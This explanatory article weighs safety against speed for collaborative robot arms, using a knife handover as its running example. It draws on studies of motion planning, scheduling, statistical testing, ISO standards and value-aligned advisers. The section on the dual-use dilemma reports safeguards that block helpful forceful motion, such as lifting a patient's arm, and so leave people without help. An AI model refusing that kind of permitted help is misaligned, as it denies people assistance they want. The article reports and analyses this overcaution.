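Such mistakes are also likely to repeat. Suppose the software recognizes 98 percent of knives and the language model flags 99 percent of those as dangerous near a face. About 3 percent of knife handovers would go unprotected, or 15 in a shift of 500. But if the knife on a particular bench has an unusual handle, the software could mislabel it at every handover.

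There are also too many hazards to list. With 100 kinds of object and the 12 spatial relations that Brunke and colleagues use, there are 118,800 combinations of held object, nearby object and relation to check. An object's name is not always enough to tell whether it is dangerous, because a blueberry can harm an infant but not an adult. Sinha and colleagues agree that nobody can write down every such constraint.

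A language model avoids part of this difficulty because it needs to answer only for the objects on the table. With 17 objects, as in one of Brunke and colleagues' tests, that means about 200 questions about spatial relations, each asked several times. This is manageable, but an inspector can no longer read the answers as a list before the robot starts work.

### Safety work at every stage of design

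In their September 2026 position paper, Sinha and colleagues reply that no single component should have to carry all the safety. They call it a misconception that engineers can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards, and they identify work for each stage:

- Training data should include failures and rare events, since most current collections show only experts succeeding.
- The robot's architecture can separate a planner that handles meaning from a controller that handles motion, and give the robot a memory of past mistakes.
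- Further training after the first general phase should teach safety, as it does for language models. Robotics has done much less of this so far.
- Estimates of uncertainty should show when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.
- Safeguards during use can ask a person for help or steer the arm away from trouble.
- Hardware should let the robot sense hazards and soften the effects of mistakes.

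The work on uncertainty may be the most useful for the knife. A robot that is unsure what it is holding can treat the object as sharp. Suppose a close pass with a mislabelled knife counts as 1,000 seconds lost. The detour takes only 1.2 seconds longer, so the arm should take the direct path with an object labelled a spoon only if the label is at least 99.88 percent likely to be right. Few vision systems are reliable enough to justify that much confidence, so an arm that followed this rule would take the detour for most spoons too.

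Hardware can help even when the software mislabels an object. For example, a tray that accepts only sheathed knives would still protect the person's face.

Sinha and colleagues also describe difficulties at each stage. Collecting examples of dangerous situations may put people in danger. A planner and a controller can each be sound but behave unsafely together if they represent the scene differently or get out of sync. Constant requests for help can overwhelm the people who answer them. A safeguard for a general-purpose robot may also need knowledge of nearly everything.

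The paper contains no experiment, and it does not rank the stages for a company that can afford only some of them. It leaves open whether physical and semantic safety need separate methods, and whether training for safety will weaken a robot's general skills. It is also unclear how anyone would prove that the whole design works. Sinha and colleagues observe that real-world safety tests are unsafe by definition, so the evidence will have to come largely from simulations and question-and-answer tests, which are not yet trustworthy enough for such a proof.

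## Does safety cost time?

In the handover example, protecting the person's face is assumed to take longer, 3.2 seconds instead of 2.0. Results from working systems are mixed. Thumm and Althoff's shield left an arm's success rate unchanged in one task and raised it in another, while some other filters reduced the number of tasks the robot completed. This is partly because many robots could be both quicker and safer, so an engineer can improve speed and safety before having to choose between them.

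### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of behaviours in which neither speed nor safety can improve without loss to the other. It takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Suppose the arm has a fourth path for the knife, on which it sets off towards the person's elbow, hesitates, and goes around:

| Path | Time | Closest distance to the face | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
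| Direct | 2.0 s | 0.15 m | Yes |
| Compromise | 2.8 s | 0.325 m | Yes |
| Detour | 3.2 s | 0.60 m | Yes |
| Hesitant | 3.6 s | 0.40 m | No, the detour is both quicker and safer |

Switching from the hesitant path to the detour saves the arm 0.4 seconds and keeps the blade 0.20 m farther away. This is an improvement however time is weighed against distance. Saving any more time, though, would bring the blade closer.

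Minimizing time + λ × exposure gives a path on the frontier whenever λ is above zero, provided the robot finds the minimum. A planner that considers only a few paths, or misjudges where the person will be, can easily miss it. An experiment that finds something better shows that the original robot was short of the frontier, but it cannot show that the improved robot has reached it.

The frontier between safety and speed can also move. A faster camera lets the same arm move faster at the same distance from the person, and starting early can keep the person from noticing the detour's extra 1.2 seconds. A looser definition of safety also moves the frontier, but whether that counts as progress is more debatable.

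### Keeping further away and finishing sooner

The best-known evidence that speed and safety can increase together comes from Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*. Participants did a shared task with a standard version of a robot, which took the shortest path to each goal, and an adaptive version, which used human-aware motion planning to choose paths that accounted for the person's expected next movement.

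| Measure | Adaptive robot compared with standard robot |
|---|---|
| Task completion | 5.57% faster |
| Concurrent motion | 19.9% more |
| Human idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

Participants also reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot, and more satisfied with it as a teammate.

The standard robot already took the shortest paths, so the adaptive robot cannot have saved time by travelling less. The person and the adaptive robot saved time by waiting less and working simultaneously more often. A robot on the shortest path may get in the person's way, and then one of them has to stop.

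Suppose each knife handover is part of a 30-second work cycle. A 5.57 percent saving would be about 1.7 seconds per cycle, or 14 minutes over a shift of 500 handovers, whereas the simple calculation for the detour predicted a loss of ten minutes. But the percentage may not apply to handovers, because two partners who share a bench can often keep out of each other's way, while a handover requires them to meet.

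The standard robot was also easy to beat, because it took no account of the person. The result shows that such a robot is short of the frontier, but it is weaker evidence about an arm that already plans around people. A 15.1 percent increase in distance adds little protection, since it would move the blade on the direct path from 0.15 m to about 0.17 m from the face.

### Choosing the next job to avoid slowdowns

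A robot can also save time without any change to its safety rules, by doing its jobs in a better order. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, worked with an arm whose safety system slows it near people:

actual speed = normal speed × s

The factor s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on where the robot and the person are. The scheduler can influence s only through its choice of the robot's next job, so it searches for one that will keep s high.

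In many factories, the people who program the robot's tasks do not know exactly how its safety system computes s. Manufacturers often hide the details, and a different team usually does the risk assessment. Faroni and colleagues therefore had the robot learn the effect from experience:

1. The robot does its jobs in random order while the safety system runs as usual. Ten times a second, it records its own position and goal, the person's position and goal, and the current value of s.
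2. A neural network learns to predict the average of s over the next 14 seconds or so, about the length of one job.
3. Whenever the robot finishes a job, the network predicts this average for every job available, and the robot takes the one with the highest value.

The problem is modeled as a Markov decision process with an exogenous input, which is something that changes outside the robot's control. Here that input is the person. The reward is proportional to s, so the robot gets more reward by working where it can move quickly. The network predicts only how much the person's presence will slow the arm, not the path the person will take.

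In the main experiment, a UR5e arm put small items into four boxes while a person packed, inspected and refilled at three places nearby. The arm had five speed levels, which changed at distances of 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 m. After about 90 minutes of training data, Faroni and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the next box:

| How the robot chose | Time per job | Average speed | Estimated time at full speed | Time added by slowdowns |
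|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 60% | 14.8 s | 9.9 s |
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 55% | 14.7 s | 12.1 s |
| Furthest from the person now | 24.5 s | 60% | 14.7 s | 9.8 s |
| Highest predicted speed | 18.6 s | 74% | 13.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Planning several jobs ahead | 20.3 s | 72% | 14.6 s | 5.7 s |

The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each job's time by the average speed. The safety system's slowdowns added about ten seconds to a job of 14 or 15 seconds when the robot chose at random, and about five when it used the predictions. Better scheduling halved the time lost to safety in this task, but the remaining delay was still substantial.

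Choosing the box furthest from the person was no better than choosing at random, because the person moved around so much that their current position was a poor guide to where they would be a few seconds later. Planning several jobs ahead saved time compared with random choice, but less than planning only one job ahead, partly because the planner often ran out of time before finding the best sequence.

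The gain also depends on the robot having a choice of where to go. In a second version of the task, nobody replaced a full box until all four were full, so the robot had fewer options as it worked. The saving over random choice fell from 25 to 19 percent. An arm that has to deliver a knife has no such choice, because its only destination is next to the person.

A simulation with a humanoid robot in the person's place tested a scheduler with an inaccurate model of the safety rules. Jobs took 20.1 seconds with random choice and 17.7 with accurate predictions. They took 19.3 seconds when the network had been trained on a system whose distance thresholds were 20 percent too large, which eliminated two thirds of the gain. The real safety system still set the arm's speed in every case, so bad predictions wasted time but did not weaken the protection.

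Faroni and colleagues measured the robot's time per job but not how long the robot or the person was idle, so it is unclear whether the person waited less. The person had to press a button at the start of each operation to tell the system what they were doing. The researchers acknowledge that the method suits structured work in which people repeat much the same movements.

### When harmless contact counts as safe

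Sometimes the robot can't choose a job away from the person. A robot pulling a sleeve up someone's arm must stay within a few centimetres of the arm throughout. If safety means never touching the person, a robot that is unsure where the arm will move may find no acceptable path and stop altogether. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, changed the definition. They count a motion as safe if it achieves "collision avoidance or safe impact in the event of a collision". To judge an impact, they treat the robot's gripper and the person's hand as two points with mass:

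impact potential = (1 + e) × relative speed ÷ (1/robot's mass + 1/hand's mass)

Here e is 0 if the two do not rebound and 1 if they rebound perfectly. If a 3 kg robot part hits a 0.6 kg hand at a relative speed of 0.5 m/s without rebounding, the impact potential is 0.5 ÷ (0.33 + 1.67) = 0.25. If the robot moves along with the hand, their relative speed and the impact are both close to zero, however fast they are going.

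The planner uses this definition as follows:

1. It learns from recordings how the person's hand moves in response to the robot's position. The learning method, a Gaussian process, gives both a prediction and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
2. For each of the next few steps, it computes one ellipsoid that should contain the hand's position and another that should contain its velocity.
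3. It looks for a path that ends at a standstill. At every step, the robot must either be outside the position ellipsoid or move so that an impact would be harmless at any velocity in the velocity ellipsoid.
4. It makes the first move and plans again. If it finds no new path, it continues with the old one, which ends in a stop.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the person stays safe the whole time the system runs, where the designer chooses δ. This is a much stronger guarantee than the same probability at each step. If a robot were 99.9 percent likely to be safe at each step, and the steps were independent, it would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure.

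The proof assumes that the person always responds to the same situation in the same way, moves smoothly even when the robot bumps them, and cannot be hurt by a robot that has stopped. Li and colleagues call the smoothness assumption strong but consider it reasonable for a slow robot that yields on contact.

They also found the full guarantee too conservative to use. In their experiments, they set the size of the ellipsoids by hand so that the robot could finish its task, which means the proof does not strictly cover those trials. Here too, more certainty about safety would have meant the robot got less done.

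### What an extra centimetre was worth

In the dressing trial, a robot pulled a sleeveless jacket onto one person's arm. Li and colleagues varied how far the gripper could be from the arm, to represent armholes of different sizes, and compared their planner with one that had to avoid all contact:

| Greatest distance from the arm | Harmless contact allowed | No contact allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 cm | 29.3 s | 223.5 s |
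| 8.5 cm | 23.2 s | 87.0 s |
| 9.0 cm | 22.6 s | 25.8 s |

With the tightest armhole, banning contact made the task take more than seven times as long. The strict planner could finish only after it had collected enough data on how the arm moved to shrink its ellipsoids and leave a way through. One more centimetre of room cut the difference between the planners from 194 seconds to about 3.

These are single runs with one person, so the exact times mean little, and the model assumed that she never bent her elbow. In a larger set of simulations, covering 15 combinations of surroundings and human behaviour, the planners that allowed harmless contact also reached their goal in fewer steps than the strict planner, and a higher limit on impact reduced the number of steps further. None of the planners caused an impact above its limit.

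Each step took longer to plan, however, because the computer had to process the hand's velocity as well as its position. Li and colleagues warn that the extra planning time could cancel the benefit for a robot that has to replan 50 times a second.

The comparison also gives no weight to a light bump. Someone who hates being touched by a machine might prefer to wait, and the trial did not measure how safe or comfortable the person felt. Li and colleagues changed the trade-off between safety and time by allowing contact, and whether the robot's new behaviour is as safe as the old one depends on whether the person accepts the new definition of safety.

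### Why a blade gets none of this gain

Impact potential depends on mass and speed but not sharpness. The arm in the example scores 0.25 whether it holds a spoon or a knife, which is below the limit of 1 used in the dressing trial. A planner that used this limit for a handover would allow the blade to hit the person's hand at 0.5 m/s.

A designer could set a much lower limit for knives. With a limit of zero, the blade would have to match the hand's velocity exactly. The planner can only narrow that velocity to an ellipsoid of possible values, so it could never guarantee a harmless impact and would have to avoid contact altogether, like the planner that took 223.5 seconds with the jacket.

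The assumption that stopping is a reliably safe last resort for the planner also fails when the robot is holding a knife, because a stationary blade can still cut.

Treating the two ends of the knife separately would recover part of the gain. The handle could touch the person's palm under a contact limit while the blade kept its distance from everything. Li and colleagues' planner would need a model of the knife's shape and angle to do this, because it represents everything at the end of the arm as a single point. A sheath would be simpler and would make the knife about as harmless to bump into as the spoon.

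### Safeguards that also prevent help

Safety measures can also make robots less helpful. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) studied vision-language models that generate forceful robot motion. In two case studies at the University of Colorado, safeguards reduced harmful behaviour involving forceful contact with people's bodies, but also reduced helpful behaviour. The researchers conclude that value alignment may interfere with abilities people want robots to have.

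Helping and harming a person can require nearly the same motion. A robot that lifts a patient's arm and one that twists it both grip the wrist and pull. A safeguard that cannot distinguish the two must allow both or block both, and blocking both leaves the patient without help.

On the usual definition of alignment, though, a robot that refuses a harmless lift is not well aligned, because it fails to do what the person wants. The case studies are therefore better evidence about crude safeguards than about alignment. They still matter for the handover, because a comparison that timed only completed handovers would leave out the ones that never happen when a robot refuses to touch knives.

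### What makes the conflict hard to avoid

Speed and safety conflict most when the robot has to come close to a person. Lasota and Shah's robot could take another path and Faroni and colleagues' robot could fill another box, but the dressing robot had no such alternative. The jacket task also shows that the delay can increase abruptly. An engineer could measure no delay at 9 cm and a large one at 8 cm.

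A cautious robot loses more time working close to people when they are unpredictable, because it has to leave room for everything they might do. But *Considering Human Behavior in Motion Planning for Smooth Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) points out that people working close to a robot are easier to predict than people in general, because the task and the surroundings restrict how they can move. Someone who sits at a bench and reaches for the same tools all day, for example, is easier to predict than a visitor who wanders over to watch.

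Poor sensing can add more time than the detour itself. Under the separation rule described earlier, an arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds completes the detour in 4.8 seconds if the blade stays 0.60 m from the face. If a slower camera raises the reaction time to 0.2 seconds, the distance at which the arm must stop grows from 0.32 to 0.48 m, and the distance it needs for full speed grows from 0.74 to 0.95 m. At 0.60 m, the arm may then move at only 0.13 m/s, and the detour takes about 12.5 seconds.

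The extra tenth of a second in the camera therefore adds almost eight seconds to every handover. A faster camera would recover that time without bringing the blade any closer, but a production engineer who saw only the slow arm might ask for a smaller safety distance instead.

A sharp tool rules out the easiest way for a robot to work close to a person, which is to allow gentle contact. A knife handover always ends with the robot bringing a sharp tool to the person's hand, so some conflict between safety and speed will remain even with an excellent camera and a predictable person. A company can reduce that conflict with a sheath, a better sensor or a more regular task, without requiring anyone to accept a blade closer to their face.

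## Must a safety limit hold every time or on average?

Something will eventually go wrong when a robot passes knives all day, even with a sheath and a good camera. Engineers disagree about whether to limit how often this happens or to rule it out for every motion the arm makes.

Thumm and Althoff, whose shield checks each motion before the arm makes it, argue that even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable near people. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, consider such guarantees impractical for robots that run large AI models in varied surroundings, because the number of situations to check grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. They want engineers to prove instead that

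probability of failure < θ

where θ (theta) is a threshold that society accepts, and to keep lowering θ as robots improve. They cite existing thresholds of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects.

A low θ is much stricter than the limit on average exposure that let the arm pass close to the face one time in five, but it still allows some failures.

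### What 99.9 percent means at a workbench

A policy that is safe in 99.9 percent of handovers fails about once in 1,000. That is one failure every 20 days at a bench with 50 handovers a day, and one every two days at a bench with 500. A threshold of one failure in 10,000 handovers would allow one every 200 days at the quieter bench. That may be acceptable if the robot drops a parcel when it fails, but not if it cuts someone.

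Even a 99.9 percent success rate takes a lot of testing to establish. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls to 5 percent after 2,995 trials. A tester who sees about 3,000 handovers without a failure can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule that n trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n.

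| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | At 50 a day | At 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days | under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days | 60 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 164 years | 16 years |

With a single failure, the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

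Most robot experiments are far smaller. Twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9 percent, and 50 with a rate of up to 5.8 percent. The robot arm tested by Mulkana and colleagues stayed within its force limit in all 360 handovers, which rules out a failure rate above about 0.8 percent, or four failures in a shift of 500 handovers.

Even that is optimistic, because only 12 people took part. *Physical AI* warns that trials with a shared set-up or operator may not be independent. If the arm tends to fail with particular people, the experiment amounts to 12 trials, and the arm could fail with up to 22 percent of people.

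### Testing a learned policy from the outside

A company that buys a learned policy often cannot see how it works. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test that needs only the policy's inputs and outputs. The buyer runs independent episodes, counts the failures, and calculates an upper limit on the true failure rate with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is valid even for small samples. For the meat-cutting robot whose camera missed 3 hands in 50, the measured rate is 6 percent but the upper limit is about 15 percent. The buyer accepts the policy only if the upper limit is no higher than the failure rate they have decided to tolerate. They have to choose that rate themselves, because more trials can only make the estimate more certain.

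An episode counts as a failure if the robot exceeds its safety budget or does not finish the task, so an arm that never touched knives would fail. The budget applies to each episode separately, so a close pass is a failure however many safe handovers surround it. The buyer also repeats the test with increasing noise in the robot's sensors and movements, to map the conditions in which the policy still succeeds. GS and colleagues tried this on simulated control tasks, not on handovers.

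Most of today's learned policies would fail such a test quickly. In *SafeManip* (2026), each policy broke at least one safety rule in 29 to 42 percent of its runs on one set of simulated tasks. Even at 29 percent, a policy has only a 3 percent chance of completing ten runs without a violation, so thousands of trials are necessary only for policies that are already good.

Researchers can reduce the number of real trials in several ways. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) concentrates on critical situations that are rare in ordinary testing. Suppose the arm can fail only when the person leans forward, which happens in one handover in 1,000. A tester then needs about 3,000 successful trials with someone leaning forward,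 instead of 3 million ordinary ones, to show that the overall failure rate is below one in a million. But the tester has to know that leaning is that rare and that nothing else causes a failure.

Simulation has a similar weakness. He et al. show that a tester must add three errors to the failure rate measured in simulation: sampling error, the difference between the simulated and real robot, and the difference between the simulated and real surroundings. If either difference could hide one failure in 1,000, no amount of simulation can establish a failure rate as low as one in a million.

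### The failure rate behind an absolute rule

ISO requires the arm to be at rest before a person can reach it, and specifies no acceptable failure rate. But meeting this requirement depends on a scanner, a controller and brakes, any of which can fail.

ISO 13849-1, the basic safety standard for machine controls, therefore grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. The grades are called performance levels. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the limits, and the last column below works out what they mean for 1,000 arms that each run for 2,000 hours a year:

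| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year among 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

The required level depends on the robot. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain the two classes in ISO 10218-1:2025:

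- A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg and cannot exceed 0.25 m/s or 50 newtons even with its safety functions off. Those functions need only reach level b.
- All other robots are Class II and need level d. They must also either keep their safety functions working after a single fault or have a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The force limit for Class I assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 cm². The blade edge in the earlier pressure example had 1/25 of that area, so even a very weak robot can be dangerous with a knife.

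For the finished application, IBF Solutions lists level d as the default for a protective stop and level c for an emergency stop. Designers can choose another level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

Industry therefore also tolerates failures, but far fewer. With 500 handovers in an eight-hour shift, level d allows at most one dangerous failure in 62.5 million handovers. A policy that is safe 99.9 percent of the time fails 62,500 times as often.

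Engineers calculate this rate from the expected life of each component and the share of faults the system can detect, rather than running an arm for millions of hours to measure it. They also use redundancy. If two devices can each stop the arm and each fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million demands, provided their failures are independent. About 3,000 trials of each device would support that figure, with slightly less confidence than 3 million trials of the pair. But two cameras with the same software may well miss the same hand, so their failures can't be assumed to be independent.

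The comparison with learned policies fails for software. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the standard's section on software has no specific requirements for AI. A hand detector can overlook hands even if its hardware almost never fails, and the hardware's calculated failure rate would not reveal this.

### What a proof of safety assumes

Formal guarantees have a different weakness, which is that they hold only while their assumptions do. For the knife, five matter most.

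Thumm and Althoff take their cap of 2 m/s on the person's speed from the standard ISO 13855:2010. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, which builds on their shield, cites the same standard for a cap of 1.6 m/s. With the 1.6 m/s cap, an arm that needs 0.2 seconds and 0.05 m to stop would start braking when a hand was 0.37 m away. A hand moving at 2 m/s would hit the blade 0.16 seconds later, while the blade was still moving at 0.10 m/s.

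Both shields assume that the robot can measure the person's position to within a known error. That assumption fails when a camera misses a hand entirely, even if it locates every hand it detects to within a centimetre.

A held knife needs its own capsule, just as each segment of the arm does. If the designer allowed for a 15 cm blade and a worker loads a 25 cm one, the last 10 cm are outside the space the shield checks. A wrong label could have the same effect.

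Even the later framework's formal guarantee relies on a percentile. To decide whether the arm could clamp part of someone's body, the framework uses body measurements that 95 percent of people do not exceed, so someone has to tell the system when a particularly large person is working beside it.

Both shields treat a stopped robot as harmless. Suppose the shield has stopped the arm with the blade 0.15 m from the person's face, and the person leans forward at 0.5 m/s to look for a dropped screw. Their face reaches the blade in 0.3 seconds. The guarantee still holds because the arm has not moved, and Thumm and Althoff would classify the collision as safe.

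The later framework assumes that people do not actively move into hurtful contact, so it treats the robot's speed as the maximum collision speed. In this example the robot is still, which gives a contact speed of zero, although the person is moving at 0.5 m/s. A 4.5 kg head at that speed would have about 0.56 joules of kinetic energy, all of which the calculation would leave out. The assumption is reasonable for a padded arm but not for a blade.

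A designer can correct it by redefining the safe state, for instance as an arm stopped with the blade turned away or at least 0.60 m from the face. The shield then has to verify a route to that state before every move, which is harder than verifying that the arm can brake.

The contact limits themselves can also be wrong. The later framework cites experiments on skin damage in which ISO's limits were too high for sharp or edged objects that clamp part of the body.

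### The price of wider assumptions

Defenders of formal guarantees reply that people can check stated assumptions and widen them. A company can measure how fast its workers' hands move and enter a higher speed. If the arm brakes as hard as before and the blade stays 0.60 m from the face throughout the detour, the cost is:

| Assumed top speed of the person | Distance needed to stop from 0.50 m/s | Fastest safe speed at 0.60 m | Time for the detour |
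|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0.37 m | 0.50 m/s | 3.2 s |
| 2 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.50 m/s | 3.2 s |
| 3 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.46 m/s | 3.4 s |
| 4 m/s | 0.85 m | 0.36 m/s | 4.5 s |

The arm's normal speed is 0.50 m/s, though it could go faster under the first two assumptions. Allowing for 3 m/s adds about two minutes to a shift of 500 handovers, and allowing for 4 m/s adds about ten minutes.

He and colleagues object that a model wide enough to cover every rare case makes a robot far too cautious. This objection is strong for a car in traffic or a robot that does housework, but weaker for an arm at a bench, where the designer needs to allow for only a few quantities and can easily work out how much extra caution each one requires.

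They suggest combining the two approaches, with a proof for the situations a model can cover and a statistical limit on failures in the rest. For the knife, the proof could cover hands moving at up to 3 m/s and located by the camera to within a centimetre. Trials would then estimate how often a hand is faster or the camera loses it. This is more convincing than either method alone, because the proof covers most handovers and the trials show how often its assumptions fail. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and a new worker or different lighting could change the failure rate.

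### A bump and an eye injury

Whether an average is acceptable also depends on what happens when the robot fails. Suppose a designer scores a bump as 1 and the loss of an eye as 100,000. An arm that bumps people 100 times a shift then has the same average harm score as one that destroys an eye once in 1,000 shifts. Hardly anyone would consider these equally bad. Bumps heal, but a lost eye is permanent, and other people's safe handovers don't make up for it to the person who was injured. Raising the score for an eye to a million doesn't solve the problem, because some larger number of bumps would still count as equal to one lost eye.

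*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) evaluates both how likely a household robot is to make harmful contact when it fails and how severe that contact would be, so that the robot can account for both when it plans. That should help it choose between paths, but severe injuries also need their own limit. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sets separate limits in its test for deploying robot policies, allowing a policy to drop up to 3 percent of objects but not to have a single collision. How strict the collision rule is depends on the number of trials, however, because 100 trials without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 3 percent.

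Severity also affects what evidence anyone can collect. A company could run 3,000 handovers with volunteers to measure how often a padded arm bumps them, but it could not run 3 million with a bare blade, and no one should volunteer for a trial in which they could lose an eye.

Testers can record near misses instead and extrapolate. In road safety, researchers use extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest values in a set of measurements, to estimate the risk of a crash from how narrowly cars miss each other. Testers could estimate the risk of injury in the same way from the closest distance between blade and face in each handover. But He and colleagues warn that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice. Testers would also learn little from thousands of handovers with someone sitting still about the risk when that person leans forward.

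An acceptable average is therefore the wrong goal when a robot arm holds a bare blade near someone's face, and testing alone could not show that the arm had met a strict enough limit. The designer has to make the injury physically difficult, with a verified stop, a blade that points away from the person, or a sheath. With a secure sheath, the worst likely outcome is a bump, and the designer can use six shifts of trials to check whether bumps are rare enough.

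## Who may set the balance between speed and caution?

Trials can show how often a robot bumps someone with a sheathed knife, but someone has to decide how many bumps are too many and how much time is worth spending to avoid them. That could be the person in the chair, whose λ the robot can try to learn. It could also be the designer, the employer or the committees that write standards, none of whom is exposed to the blade.

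Most research on value alignment assumes that the robot should adopt the person's weights. Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang noticed that hardly anyone had tested whether this helps. They studied this first in a simulation, described in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, and then with people.

### Advice on when to use protection

In the task, a person plays a soldier searching 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each site, a drone estimates the chance of a threat inside, and a robot adviser recommends either sending for an armoured robot or going straight in. The armoured robot protects the soldier but takes time to arrive. The person makes the final decision.

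Person and adviser each have their own reward:

reward = −(health weight × health loss) − (time weight × time loss)

The two weights add up to 1, and the health weight divided by the time weight plays the same part as λ in the handover. In the simulation, meeting a threat without protection costs 10 units of health, and using the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. The weights then determine when protection is worthwhile:

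| Health weight | Cost of using protection | Cost of meeting a threat without it | Protection pays if the chance of a threat is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 | never |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | never |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 11% |

The simulation represents trust as a number between 0 and 1. Trust tends to rise when the advice turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the person's own weights, and to fall otherwise. The more the person trusts the adviser, the more likely they are to follow its advice. The adviser infers the person's weights from their choices, taking into account that people sometimes follow advice only because they trust the adviser.

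Trust could end up very low when a cautious person had a risk-taking adviser, or the reverse. It fell much further when 70 percent of sites held a threat than when 30 percent did. When threats were rare, even an adviser whose weights differed from the person's kept their trust. An adviser that adapted to the person kept their trust at every threat level, while one with fixed, equal weights lost the trust of cautious people as threats became more common.

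Risk here means how often a threat appears. A knife near a face poses a different kind of risk, because the person seldom leans forward but the injury could be permanent. If the simulation is a fair guide, someone could go on trusting a robot arm with the wrong λ for months before it cut them.

### When careful advice looks wrong

Matching the adviser's weights to the person's did not always produce trust. When both were extremely cautious, trust stayed very low, because the adviser planned for events that might not happen and the person judged it by the outcome.

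At a site with a 30 percent chance of a threat and a health weight of 0.9, using protection carries a penalty of 1, while going without it carries an average penalty of 2.7, so the adviser rightly recommends protection. But in 70 percent of such cases there is no threat, and the person sees only that they waited unnecessarily.

The detour has the same problem. If someone leans forward during one handover in 1,000, the arm appears to waste 1.2 seconds in each of the other 999. At 500 handovers a shift, the person would see a reason for the detour about once every two shifts, and might well ask for a faster robot in the meantime.

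However, Bhat and his co-authors had programmed the simulated people to judge by outcomes, so this result follows from that assumption and does not show how real people behave. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports contrary evidence. When tasks succeeded, people's trust changed less favourably if the risk of failure had been higher, at least under a medium workload, while the reward they earned made no significant difference. People can sometimes see a risk even when nothing goes wrong, such as when a blade is 15 cm from their eyes.

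The simulation led its designers to doubt that a robot should always fully adopt a person's weights. They suggest looking for a middle ground, particularly for very cautious people, and add that a person's values may not be the best for the task.

### Three advisers and 54 students

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, worked with Lyons and Yang to test the idea on 54 University of Michigan students, who played the search task as a video game. Calling the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it cost 5 points of health. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different adviser each time:

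- The non-learner assumed that the student had the same weights as it did.
- The non-adaptive learner inferred the student's weights and used them to predict what the student would do, but based its advice on its own weights.
- The adaptive learner inferred the student's weights and adopted them.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the advisers started from an estimate of typical weights, taken from earlier players of the same game. In the second, with 24 students, the advisers started by treating every weight as equally likely.

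| | Typical weights: non-learner | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | No information: non-learner | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
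| Workload (0 to 100) | 37 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Team performance | 61 | 60 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 52 |

Adapting helped a great deal when the adviser had no information about the student. Trust, agreement and intended reliance rose, and students felt less frustrated and thought they had done better. Their actual performance did not improve significantly, probably because they had enough information to decide well without the adviser. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported the same pattern in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, which studied 12 students who may be among these 24.

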